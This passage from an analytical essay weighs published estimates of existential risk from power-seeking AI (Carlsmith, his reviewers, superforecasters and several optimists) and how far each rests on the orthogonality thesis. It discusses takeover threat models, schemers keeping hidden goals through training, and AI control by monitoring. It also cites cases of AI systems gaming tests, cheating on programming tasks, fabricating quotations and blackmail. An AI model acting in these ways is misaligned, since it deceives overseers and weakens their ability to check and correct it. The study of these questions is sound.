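| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
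| High-impact failures | Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six steps gives 5.1%. He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to over 10%, without revising the individual steps. In an October 2023 post, he wrote that other people's lower estimates had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning, but he gave no new total.

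The figures for timelines and incentives are probably the most out of date. Anyone who now assumes that APS systems are coming and that companies want to build them can set both steps to 100%, and multiplying the other four then gives 9.9%.

When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. If an argument about the orthogonality thesis changed his total by one or two percentage points, the change would be too small to distinguish from this variation.

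### Where Carlsmith relies on the thesis

Carlsmith names the orthogonality thesis only in a footnote to his discussion of the catastrophe step. There he considers whether an AI takeover might be fine because all sufficiently intelligent systems would arrive at similar objectives. He rejects the moral realist's reason for expecting this, which is that any mind that understood moral truths would act on them. If an AI programmed to lose at chess is made more intelligent, he does not expect it to realise that it ought to win, or that it ought to reduce poverty instead.

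Another possible reason is that intelligent agents might find cooperation advantageous. Carlsmith finds this harder to assess, but he thinks it would be unwise to rely on it when AI systems are much more powerful than people. In the footnote he points out that value convergence is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which only concerns what is possible in principle.

Convergence can hardly affect the total at this step. Carlsmith gives only a 5% chance that permanent disempowerment would not be a catastrophe, and that 5% covers every reason for optimism, including the possibility that the AI systems would be conscious and lead good lives. If he ruled out all of these reasons, the step would rise from 95% to 100% and the total from 5.1% to 5.4%.

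The alignment step depends more heavily on the thesis, although Carlsmith does not mention it there. He expects advanced systems to understand what people want, because this is useful for so many tasks. The difficulty is getting them to pursue it for its own sake. This assumes the practical reading of the thesis, that greater capability does not bring good values by itself. If it did, the claim made in the alignment step would probably be false.

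Most of the case for this step, however, rests on the two faults in training described earlier. In one example of reward misspecification, people rated a robot's attempts to grasp an object, and the robot learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to grasp it. For goal misgeneralisation, Carlsmith cites a simulation by Ackley and Littman in which creatures evolved in a world where trees hid them from predators. The creatures became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave the trees.

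Testing may not reveal these problems. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and pause their replication during it. Carlsmith adds that people poorly understand the inner workings of modern AI systems, and that there is little room for trial and error with a system that could copy itself and resist correction.

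These examples do not show how often such faults would occur in advanced systems, and Carlsmith calls that an open empirical question. The organisms and the robot were also far too simple to be evidence of whether an intelligent system would come to care about people.

Carlsmith gives the step only 40%, even though he thinks it will be very difficult to build a system that would not seek power under any physically possible conditions. Developers only need a system that doesn't seek power in the conditions it will actually meet, and they can limit its abilities, monitor it and give it incentives to cooperate. He also finds it plausible that strongly penalising visible power-seeking during training would help a lot. His optimism about alignment therefore comes from what developers can do, not from an assumption that intelligence brings good values.

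### Twelve reviewers

The reviewers included the philosophers Ben Levinstein and David Wallace, as well as Tarsney and Thorstad, who later wrote the papers on power-seeking mentioned above. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are forecasters, Neel Nanda studies the inner workings of AI systems, and Ben Garfinkel works on AI governance. Leopold Aschenbrenner later worked on AI safety at OpenAI. Two reviewers were anonymous.

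The highest estimate came from Nate Soares. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he shortens the argument to three steps and gives them 85%, 95% and 95%, for a combined estimate of 77%, which he thinks is too low. He also gives quick figures for all six original steps, which come to 69%.

The reviewers' probabilities, in per cent:

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
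|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 69 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| *Carlsmith* | *65* | *80* | *40* | *65* | *40* | *95* | *5* |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none given | 2 |
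| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99 | 50 | none given | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | under 0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

No single step explains the spread. Without the two reviewers who gave the lowest estimates, the highest figure is 9.5 times the lowest for high-impact failures, 9 times for timelines, 6 times for alignment difficulty, almost 5 times for disempowerment, and only 2 times for incentives and for catastrophe.

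Aschenbrenner gives the alignment step 40%, as Carlsmith does, but his total is a tenth of Carlsmith's. He expects APS systems to take longer, thinks failures would be easier to correct, and doubts that losing power to AI would be a catastrophe. The first anonymous reviewer's probability that alignment is difficult is twice Carlsmith's, but the reviewer expects early warnings to prompt people to act before any trillion-dollar failure, and so arrives at a total of 2%.

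Alignment difficulty matters more in the comparison between Lifland and Garfinkel. Lifland's total is 74 times Garfinkel's. The alignment step contributes a factor of 5, disempowerment 2.7, timelines 2.2 and high-impact failures 1.8, and the other two steps make up the rest.

The two lowest totals depend on much more extreme figures. Thorstad gives alignment difficulty a probability of one in a thousand, but he is also very sceptical about disempowerment. If he adopted Carlsmith's 40% for the alignment step and changed nothing else, his total would rise 400-fold and still be below 0.01%. The second anonymous reviewer may have misunderstood the question when giving a figure for the catastrophe step, so it would be risky to rely heavily on that total.

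No reviewer's main objection is that intelligence brings good values. Aschenbrenner comes closest, since he thinks AI systems that escape correction would probably be only slightly misaligned and might have better values than humans anyway. Slight misalignment could result from decent training, so this is not clearly a claim about intelligence. It also affects only his 50% for the catastrophe step. If he raised that to 95%, his total would go from 0.5% to 1%.

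Wallace suspects that nobody will learn how to build APS systems without also learning a good deal about their goals, and the first anonymous reviewer considers a similar possibility. Capability would then be linked to safety through what engineers know. Greater intelligence would still not make a paperclip maximiser kind, but engineers who knew enough to build one would also know enough to avoid building it.

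Garfinkel and Thorstad have doubts about instrumental convergence. Garfinkel also thinks it may be easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power. Tarsney finds it plausible that, in some scenarios where AI takes power, humans ought to have given it power anyway. That is a moral judgement about who should have power, and an AI could deserve some power without sharing human values.

Soares thinks the argument works even if alignment is not extraordinarily hard, as long as the first team with a sufficiently capable system can't solve it before someone deploys one. He compares the hope that alignment will be easy to a programmer's hope that the code will have no bugs. He also expects people to behave badly under pressure. If a system drew up plans to kill everyone, he can imagine its developers retraining it until the plans no longer appeared, without fixing the cause.

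Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about what would happen after a serious accident. Soares doubts that a trillion-dollar failure would come before a fatal one, because he thinks few systems would be capable enough to cause the first but not the second. He also thinks people would waste the warning, as he believes they did with the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith points to the strong public reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller accidents. If an AI had killed 50 million people, he could imagine research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centres. This disagreement is about institutions, and they could settle it without considering the range of possible minds.

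### The superforecasters' answers

Superforecasters are people with a strong record of predicting world events. Good Judgment, a company that organises them, had a group review the report with funding from Open Philanthropy. They began by forecasting alone, then questioned each other's views and made their final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith compares the medians with his own original figures:

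| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Total | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic about alignment than Carlsmith, although their total was lower. Their figures for the first three steps alone would make the risk about twice as high as his. Their figures for the last three reduce it by a factor of almost 50, and the eightfold difference over disempowerment accounts for the largest part of this. They thought it fairly likely that developers would struggle to build safe systems, but not that the resulting failures would overwhelm humanity.

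One superforecaster with AI expertise shows the same pattern in an extreme form. This forecaster put alignment difficulty at 37.5%, close to Carlsmith's 40%, but put disempowerment and catastrophe at only 0.1% each.

Belief in value convergence may partly explain the superforecasters' 40% on the catastrophe step, since someone who expects AI rulers to have good values should give a low figure there. A different idea of what counts as a catastrophe would have the same effect. Carlsmith regards this step as largely a question of ethics, so he is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Even if belief in convergence explained the whole difference between their 40% and Carlsmith's 95%, it would matter little, because using his figure raises the product of the superforecasters' medians from 0.2% to only 0.5%.

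The forecasters also answered a question that did not use the six steps. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it did, loss of control over it would lead to extinction or drastically reduce humanity's potential by 2200. The 6% is higher than their 1% partly because it is conditional on the technology arriving and covers another 130 years.

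Carlsmith did not move his estimate far towards the superforecasters' total. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how much weight to give their numbers on questions about the distant future, where their record is less well established.

### Adding a discount for convergence

To apply the earlier formula to these estimates, we can multiply the alignment step by 1 − *c*, where *c* is again the chance that capability alone brings safe values in time. Because the steps are multiplied together, the total falls by the same proportion:

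| | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.3 | *c* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares, six steps | 69% | 62% | 48% | 28% |
| Lifland | 30% | 27% | 21% | 12% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 4.6% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| Garfinkel | 0.41% | 0.36% | 0.28% | 0.16% |

Applying this discount assumes that the original figures include no allowance for convergence. If a reviewer had already lowered their estimate for the alignment step for this reason, the discount would count the same doubt twice, and the true effect would be smaller.

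Soares's original total is about 170 times Garfinkel's, but a *c* of 0.6 lowers an estimate only 2.5-fold. If nothing else changed, *c* would have to be 0.93 to lower Soares's total to Carlsmith's 5.1%, and 0.994 to lower it to Garfinkel's. A *c* of 0.994 means near certainty that capability makes AI safe.

Suppose instead that Soares and Garfinkel agreed about how difficult alignment is, for any reason, such as convergence or better training methods. If both used Garfinkel's 15%, Soares's total would fall to 11.5%. If both used Soares's 90%, Garfinkel's would rise to 2.4%. Either way, Soares's estimate would still be 28 times higher. Their disagreement about the alignment step is important, but most of the gap between their totals comes from the other steps.

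### Steps chosen to fit a total

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner also split p(doom) into four factors. Unlike Carlsmith and his reviewers, they worked backward from totals that well-known people had given and assigned the factors values that would produce those totals.

Fitting factor values to a person's total can show what they might believe, but not what they do believe, because many sets of values have the same product. Four factors of about 56% each give a total of 10%, as do three factors of 100% and one of 10%. In the first set, the optimism comes equally from moderate doubts about all four factors, while in the second it comes entirely from one factor. The fitted values therefore provide no independent evidence about whether the named people disagree over orthogonality.

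### Does multiplying steps make the total too low?

Soares objects to the method itself. People who want to seem reasonable avoid very high probabilities, so they tend to hedge at every step. At about 50% per step, three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps. He thinks later steps should often be close to 100%, because whatever made the earlier steps come true would probably make the later ones likely too.

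Soares also points out that one could split up the argument for survival instead. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone who gave these conditions 50%, 75% and 60% would find only a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares does not endorse those numbers, but uses them to show that the same cautious habit can produce a low or a high risk estimate, depending on whether catastrophe or survival is split into a list of conditions.

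Lifland has a related concern that Carlsmith's steps lead readers to ask whether a particular set of AI systems would take over, when safety requires that nobody, anywhere, deploys a system that would. He argues that this could be hard to achieve with many developers, and that very high probabilities of failure might be justified even though they feel overconfident. Carlsmith agrees that this is necessary for safety, but he thinks that estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other issues, such as human misuse of AI.

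In *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, a forum discussion of the report, one commenter similarly objected that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that there will be no disaster, which seemed far too confident. In the same discussion, Carlsmith accepted that splitting an argument into many steps can cause errors, but answered that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to go wrong for it to be true.

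Some claims require several things to happen, and it would be a mistake not to multiply their probabilities. Carlsmith's example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He thinks the argument for AI catastrophe has at least three distinct parts: advanced AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. He considers Soares's argument for survival less clear-cut, because humanity might survive without meeting all three of its conditions.

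Carlsmith had already tried a version with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This is only weak evidence against the bias, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. In his exchange with Soares, he also conceded that a world with a trillion dollars of damage might be more likely to end in complete disempowerment than his figures implied, and said he was considering revising that step.

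The reviewers' numbers give some idea of how large the bias might be. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate is 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, against an overall estimate of 1%, although some of that difference could come from multiplying medians instead of each person's own figures. Soares's total falls only from 77% to 69% when he uses six steps instead of three. His estimate is still 13 times Carlsmith's when both use the same steps, so the method explains little of their disagreement.

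Multiplying can also exaggerate the importance of the orthogonality thesis if the same doubt about it is counted at several steps. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that capability brings values that would keep people safe. That possibility bears on alignment difficulty, high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe. But if AI systems have already turned out to be misaligned and power-seeking, capability has not made them safe, and the later steps should not be discounted for that possibility again. Taking 30% off once lowers Carlsmith's 5.1% to 3.6%, while taking it off at all four steps lowers it to 1.2%.

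## Low estimates whose authors accept the thesis

Someone can accept the orthogonality thesis and still think AI is very unlikely to destroy humanity. One commenter on a public debate about AI risk wrote that the thesis was correct "in the limit and probably in practice", and agreed that a paperclip maximiser could exist. But the commenter thought the thesis showed only that rogue AI is possible. They put existential risk from AI at 0.01% at most, without giving a timeframe, and worried mainly about people misusing AI.

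Better-known optimists are rarely so explicit. Some concede in passing that an AI could have terrible goals, and others never discuss it. Most expect people to prevent the danger through training, repeated correction or limits on what AI can do. These are reasons for a low *m* in the earlier formula, the risk that remains if capability does not bring safe values by itself.

### LeCun and the drive to dominate

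Yann LeCun, who considers the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe effectively zero, begins his best-known argument by separating intelligence from motivation, as the thesis does. People often take him for an opponent of the thesis. Some who heard him debate the subject thought he was claiming that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be beneficial because of its intelligence, which would contradict the thesis.

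In a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself create a wish to dominate. Humans fear death and compete for status because evolution favoured ancestors who did. AI has no such history, so it would have these drives only if someone built them in.

LeCun's conclusion that we needn't fear intelligence will make a machine ambitious rests on a form of the orthogonality thesis. If an intelligent agent can have almost any final goal, it can have one that has nothing to do with ruling over others. This is compatible with Bostrom's conclusion from the thesis, that we can't count on intelligence to make a machine kind.

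They disagree about instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine that doesn't value power for its own sake might still seek it as a means to another goal. In an online exchange about the essay, the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. LeCun replied that this reason disappears once the robot has delivered the coffee. He added that people would have to be extraordinarily stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.

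LeCun's low risk estimate depends on engineers being sensible and their safeguards working. He already argues from a version of the orthogonality thesis, so proving it to him would not raise his estimate. Evidence that engineers will be careless or that their safeguards will fail might raise it.

### Training an AI to be good

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who also criticized counting arguments, argued more broadly for optimism in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from future AI at about 1%, which they called "a tail risk worth considering". The essay discusses what would happen to an AI that was secretly planning to kill people, so they treat such a system as conceivable, but they think training is very unlikely to produce one.

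Belrose and Pope's low estimate rests mainly on how neural networks learn. A network's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In gradient descent, the standard training method, a computer works out how a small change to each weight would affect the network's performance, then adjusts them all in the direction that helps. Developers can therefore change the network itself, whereas parents can only influence a child's brain from outside, through rewards, punishments and example, and most children still grow up reasonably decent. Belrose and Pope argue that a secret murder plot would not survive training, because gradient descent would turn the circuits used for plotting into something that improved performance.

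Developers also control everything a network is trained on. They can put it in simulated situations, erase its memory and repeat the experiment, which no psychologist can do with a person.

Belrose and Pope expect an AI to learn human values early. Nearly everyone in a society understands its values, and children learn them within a few years, so the values can't be very complicated. An AI that learned morality before it acquired dangerous abilities would want to help people keep it moral as it grew more powerful.

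*Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* objects that gradient descent improves performance whatever the motive behind it. Training would therefore make one of Carlsmith's schemers better at scoring highly without changing what it wants. Belrose and Pope's argument works only if keeping a hidden goal lowers the network's performance. If the goal doesn't affect performance, or gives the AI an extra reason to try hard, training would not tend to remove it.

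Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, makes the same point as Carlsmith, that an AI could understand what humans want without caring about it. Pope replied in the comments that Soares had misread the argument, which is about the order in which an AI learns things. Pope argued that human values are easy to learn and to connect to decisions, so an AI would become aligned before it could destroy civilisation by itself.

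This answer comes close to rejecting the practical reading of the thesis. Pope expects this order on "any natural progression up the learning capacity ladder", which seems to imply that growing capability itself brings good values. But the essay also describes developers as an AI's "innate reward system", which attributes the good values to them. If AIs gain these values only because developers reward good behaviour, Belrose and Pope can accept the practical reading in full.

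### Easy solutions that people don't use

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, assumes for the sake of argument that the technical problem has an easy solution. He still thinks a catastrophic takeover is likely, because some people won't use the solution. Someone who badly wants to win a war, get rich or invent better solar cells may decide to build an AI that pursues the same goal just as hard. Others may feel it is wrong to create only obedient machines, trust a guardrail that doesn't work, or want to see what happens. A few would welcome AI as humanity's successor even if humans died out.

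Byrnes therefore expects well-supervised AIs to share the world with others that ruthlessly seek power. The outcome then depends on regulation and on whether attacking is easier than defending. He thinks reasonable people can disagree about this, but he does not see how anyone who considers it carefully could put the chance of a catastrophic takeover as low as 1%. Belrose and Pope estimated the chance of extinction, a somewhat narrower outcome than takeover, though Byrnes treats the two as close. His list of reasons is also a reply to LeCun, since it explains why someone might do what LeCun considers too stupid to worry about.

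Byrnes's other main objection is that Belrose and Pope draw their evidence from large language models, the kind of AI behind current chatbots. He expects the most powerful future systems to work more like brains and to learn continuously. A person can lie in bed thinking about string theory and discover something important, so controlling what such a mind sees gives only limited control over what it thinks. People can also keep a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. Experiments on a system that never stops learning also go out of date, because everything it reads, even the morning newspaper, changes it.

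In a comment on Byrnes's post, Belrose "flatly" denied that the argument depends on language models. According to the comment, it requires only that developers can adjust the system's weights directly, and they could let a system keep learning during their experiments to see how it changed. In the same discussion, Kaj Sotala pointed out that reading a newspaper rarely transforms anyone's character. Byrnes replied that changes over years are a better comparison. He expects companies to want AIs that can learn any job, much as a startup founder does, and he doubts that a standard test before release could predict how they would turn out.

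Byrnes concedes that many of the optimistic claims seem plausible for systems trained like today's language models, though he often finds the pessimistic claims plausible too. So much of his disagreement with Belrose and Pope is about which kind of AI people will build.

### Each generation aligning the next

An estimate of 1% has to include the risk from AIs much more intelligent than the people supervising them. Belrose and Pope expect each generation of controllable AI to help control the next, "even to very high levels of capability".

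Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under Byrnes's post that this works if each generation can make sure the next is truly aligned. Developers might achieve only a weaker kind of control, in which they monitor and restrict an AI closely enough to get useful work from it without a disaster. If every AI smarter than a human were secretly hostile, and turned on people once its tasks became too hard for them to check, monitoring could keep people safe for a while, but a hostile AI would not build them a friendly successor. Greenblatt thinks even AIs with exactly human abilities would pose a substantial risk, perhaps 15%, because companies would run enormous numbers of them at high speed.

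Another researcher, Sam Marks, agreed that there are reasonable hopes for such a chain, but said that a risk below 1% didn't seem right without a concrete plan for building it. If each of ten handovers from one generation to the next has an independent 99% chance of success, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.6%. To keep the total risk to 1%, each handover must succeed about 99.9% of the time. The risk at each handover could fall over time if trustworthy AIs turned out to be better than people at aligning their successors.

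*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes how the chain might begin. Developers train an AI to follow instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months, while they can still check the results. They then ask it to build an AI they can trust with 24-month tasks. The first AI could run many copies of itself to grade one successor, or test the successor on questions whose answers only the first AI has seen. The successor would repeat the process, and no AI would have to align one vastly more intelligent than itself.

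The first AI would only need to follow instructions on tasks like those in its training. It would not have to be good enough to rule the world, a standard most humans would fail. According to the post, ordinary training methods could plausibly go further than this. Models that have learned to follow instructions when answering questions in English also follow them in programming and in other languages. If developers could run 10,000 copies of an excellent and trustworthy researcher at ten times human speed, they would get 25,000 years of research in three months.

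One commenter objected that the plan starts with an already trustworthy AI, although Claude, Anthropic's model, still cheated on hour-long programming tasks. A developer can easily check whether Claude has tampered with a program's tests, but it is much harder to tell whether a proposed change to an AI would make it more obedient or better at escaping oversight.

The post argues against Yudkowsky's near certainty of doom but doesn't offer a low estimate. It concludes that his and Soares's arguments are compatible with any probability of takeover between 10% and 90%. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes a similar position. It accepts that the fear of alien motives "has real force" but argues that developers don't need to build AIs whose long-term goals would be safe to pursue to the extreme.

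A stronger case for "alignment by default" appeared online in late 2025. Its author argued that models learn the difference between good and bad from human writing, and that further training easily steers them towards good. Models at the time were too weak to take over, but they also could not have hidden a plot in the reasoning they wrote out before answering, and the author had seen no sign of one.

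Readers disagreed about how well the models behaved. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document it couldn't read, and ChatGPT invented convincing ones. Another pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even when it was told to report that a task was impossible. These failures suggest that the models had learned to produce work that looks good, though this is far from plotting against humanity. The optimistic argument also assumes that an AI's written reasoning will keep revealing what it is doing.

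The author gave no probability of catastrophe. Even if the argument is right, the good values come from human writing and further training, so the argument does not show that an AI trained in a completely different way would acquire them.

### Correcting problems as they appear

Some optimists rely more on people noticing and correcting mistakes than on any particular training method. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, later summarised in his Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without extra work by people focused on the long-term future. That leaves a risk of about 10%, with no time limit. He expected problems to show up early, and he expected researchers to solve them because nobody wants to build a misaligned AI. He also thought it would be a mistake for a developer to race ahead,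 gaining a little more power at a slightly higher risk of extinction.

Shah does not mention the orthogonality thesis in his summary. He doubted that future systems would divide neatly into a goal and a model of the world, because the systems he knew looked more like "a grab bag of heuristics". This objection to the usual picture of a dangerous AI leaves open whether an intelligent system could have bad goals. Looking back about five months later, he wrote that most of his optimism came from expecting warning signs that researchers would not ignore, and from weaknesses in the arguments for doom.

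His estimate depends much more on how suddenly AI improves. If AI capabilities jumped discontinuously, he would put the chance of doom at 70%, though he was very unsure of this number. His overall estimate of 10% therefore implies that he gave such a jump at most about a 14% chance, since 14% of 70% is already 9.8%. Convincing him that the jump was certain would raise his estimate sevenfold and would not require any argument about machine values.

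AI Impacts also interviewed Paul Christiano, who estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%. This differs from the probability of extinction because it also counts outcomes that are only partly bad. He thought the argument for doom could fail in several ways, since there might be no serious problem, a little effort might solve it, or people might agree not to build the dangerous systems. Only the first of these could involve AI acquiring good values by itself, and there might be no serious problem for other reasons.

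*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) defends step-by-step correction against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they open by acknowledging that their critics think what the company is doing will destroy the world. The essay gives no risk estimate, but in an earlier online comment Barnett put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at less than about 20%, assuming no global pause in development.

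The founders grant that it is "logically possible" for current AIs to be hiding goals "completely orthogonal to human goals", but find it implausible because there is no specific evidence for it. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office could be acting out of generosity or planning to poison everyone, but nobody suspects poison merely because it is possible. Barnett had accepted a more practical danger the year before. He wrote in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) that AIs that do not share human preferences could emerge if technical alignment work makes too little progress. This suggests that he does not expect greater capability alone to make AIs share human preferences.

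Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, compare training to a person's upbringing: someone raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to agree. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases such as blackmail by Claude and antisemitism by Grok, xAI's chatbot, as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human vices, and rare ones. One reader of their essay objected that a superintelligence with selfish human preferences could also cause a disaster.

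They also point out that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. OpenAI did this by releasing models, finding problems and fixing them in later versions, without discovering a general solution to alignment. Cars and aeroplanes became safer in much the same way.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this method will fail for superintelligence because developers can test their ideas only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the ideas must then work on a system that could. Barnett and colleagues reply that a wide range of capability lies between those two kinds of system. They give the example of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, in which people can observe problems and correct them.

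In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Soares explains why he doesn't trust such corrections. Newton's mechanics passed many tests and still failed at high energies. Physicists could then revise the theory, but nobody could revise a theory about AI after a superintelligence had killed everyone. He adds that someone who watched squirrels reproduce successfully could not tell whether cleverer squirrels would invent birth control. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues instead that most people still want children even though humans invented birth control, so some of what evolution selected for has survived an enormous change in circumstances.

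Research into how AIs think may eventually show developers how to align them, but Soares expects it to show how to make them more capable first.

The intermediate stage that Barnett and colleagues describe is useful only if AIs reveal their faults during it. An AI that could resist people in some situations might do so clumsily, which would warn them, or it might wait until it could win. Soares needs to show that weaker systems can't provide realistic practice for handling stronger ones, and the Mechanize founders need to show the opposite. People who expect correction to work don't necessarily consider the risk tiny. One forum writer who agreed with much of the Mechanize founders' essay still gave a 10% probability of existential catastrophe.

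### Keeping AI from gaining power

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that very capable systems will become powerful, and hope that alignment will keep them from doing harm. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of alignment. Rather than rely on giving AI good values, they want to prevent the systems from gaining that much power.

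They would borrow many of the methods from other kinds of engineering. Companies can audit an AI before they use it, monitor it afterwards and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. They can give it access only to what it needs for a task, and use simpler, more reliable systems to watch over it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think markets and regulators will encourage this. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo had a strong safety culture and became the leader. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They also expect society to have decades to adapt. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from it.

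"AI as Normal Technology" describes what Narayanan and Kapoor see as the median outcome, and they have "not tried to quantify probabilities." Their view is therefore hard to compare with a p(doom) estimate. Someone could agree that AI will most likely be a normal technology and still put the chance of catastrophe at 10%.

They might object to the wording of the orthogonality thesis, because they don't think intelligence can be measured on a single scale, as it is on Bostrom's graph. But they don't argue that capable AIs will have good goals, and restricting an AI's power would make sense even if its goals were terrible.

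Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence depends on their prediction that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. If it is, people may be unable to audit or monitor it properly, which is the situation Greenblatt describes. Colleagues of Kokotajlo and Lifland, the forecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report, have disputed this prediction and several other claims, including that adoption will be slow and that control is enough without alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. They also concede that a company could become so large that its mistakes would endanger civilisation, though they see such concentrated power as a bigger problem than AI accidents.

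### If these optimists gave up on value convergence

These authors differ in how clearly they accept the thesis, and not all of them give a number:

| | Estimate | Main reason for optimism | Position on the thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Effectively zero for existential catastrophe | Intelligence brings no drive to dominate, and engineers will add safeguards | Argues from a form of it |
| Belrose and Pope, 2023 | About 1% for extinction | Training shapes networks directly, and AIs learn values early | Discuss a murderous AI but expect training to prevent it |
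| Shah, 2019 | About 10% for existential catastrophe, without extra longtermist work | Researchers will notice problems and fix them | Silent in his summary |
| Barnett and colleagues, 2025 | None | Developers correct each version | Grant that hidden, inhuman goals are logically possible |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | None | People can limit AI's power | Do not rely on AI having good values |

If all of them became certain that capability brings no good values by itself, so that *c* was 0, LeCun's estimate would not change, and neither would Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations. Shah's estimate would probably change little, since he relies mainly on researchers' response to warning signs.

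It is harder to predict how Belrose and Pope's 1% estimate would change, because it is unclear how much of the low risk they credit to capability and how much to developers. If the estimate rests entirely on what developers do, it would stay at 1%. If it combines a *c* of 0.9 with an *m* of 10%, it would rise to 10%. It would be useful to ask Pope in particular whether an AI would still learn to care about people if its developers rewarded only its skill.

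## Low estimates that rest partly on rejecting the thesis

A few people with low estimates think that intelligence tends to improve an agent's goals, so their *c* in the earlier formula is well above zero. They rarely say how much this lowers their estimates, but their other figures often limit how much it could.

### Aaronson's large angle

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some brilliant people care mostly about heroin. But he considers that combination "a nontrivial achievement", because it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that much. He therefore accepts the possibility reading of the thesis but rejects what he calls the "practically-relevant version". He proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead, in which the angle between intelligence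 and goals is large but smaller than the right angle that "orthogonal" implies.

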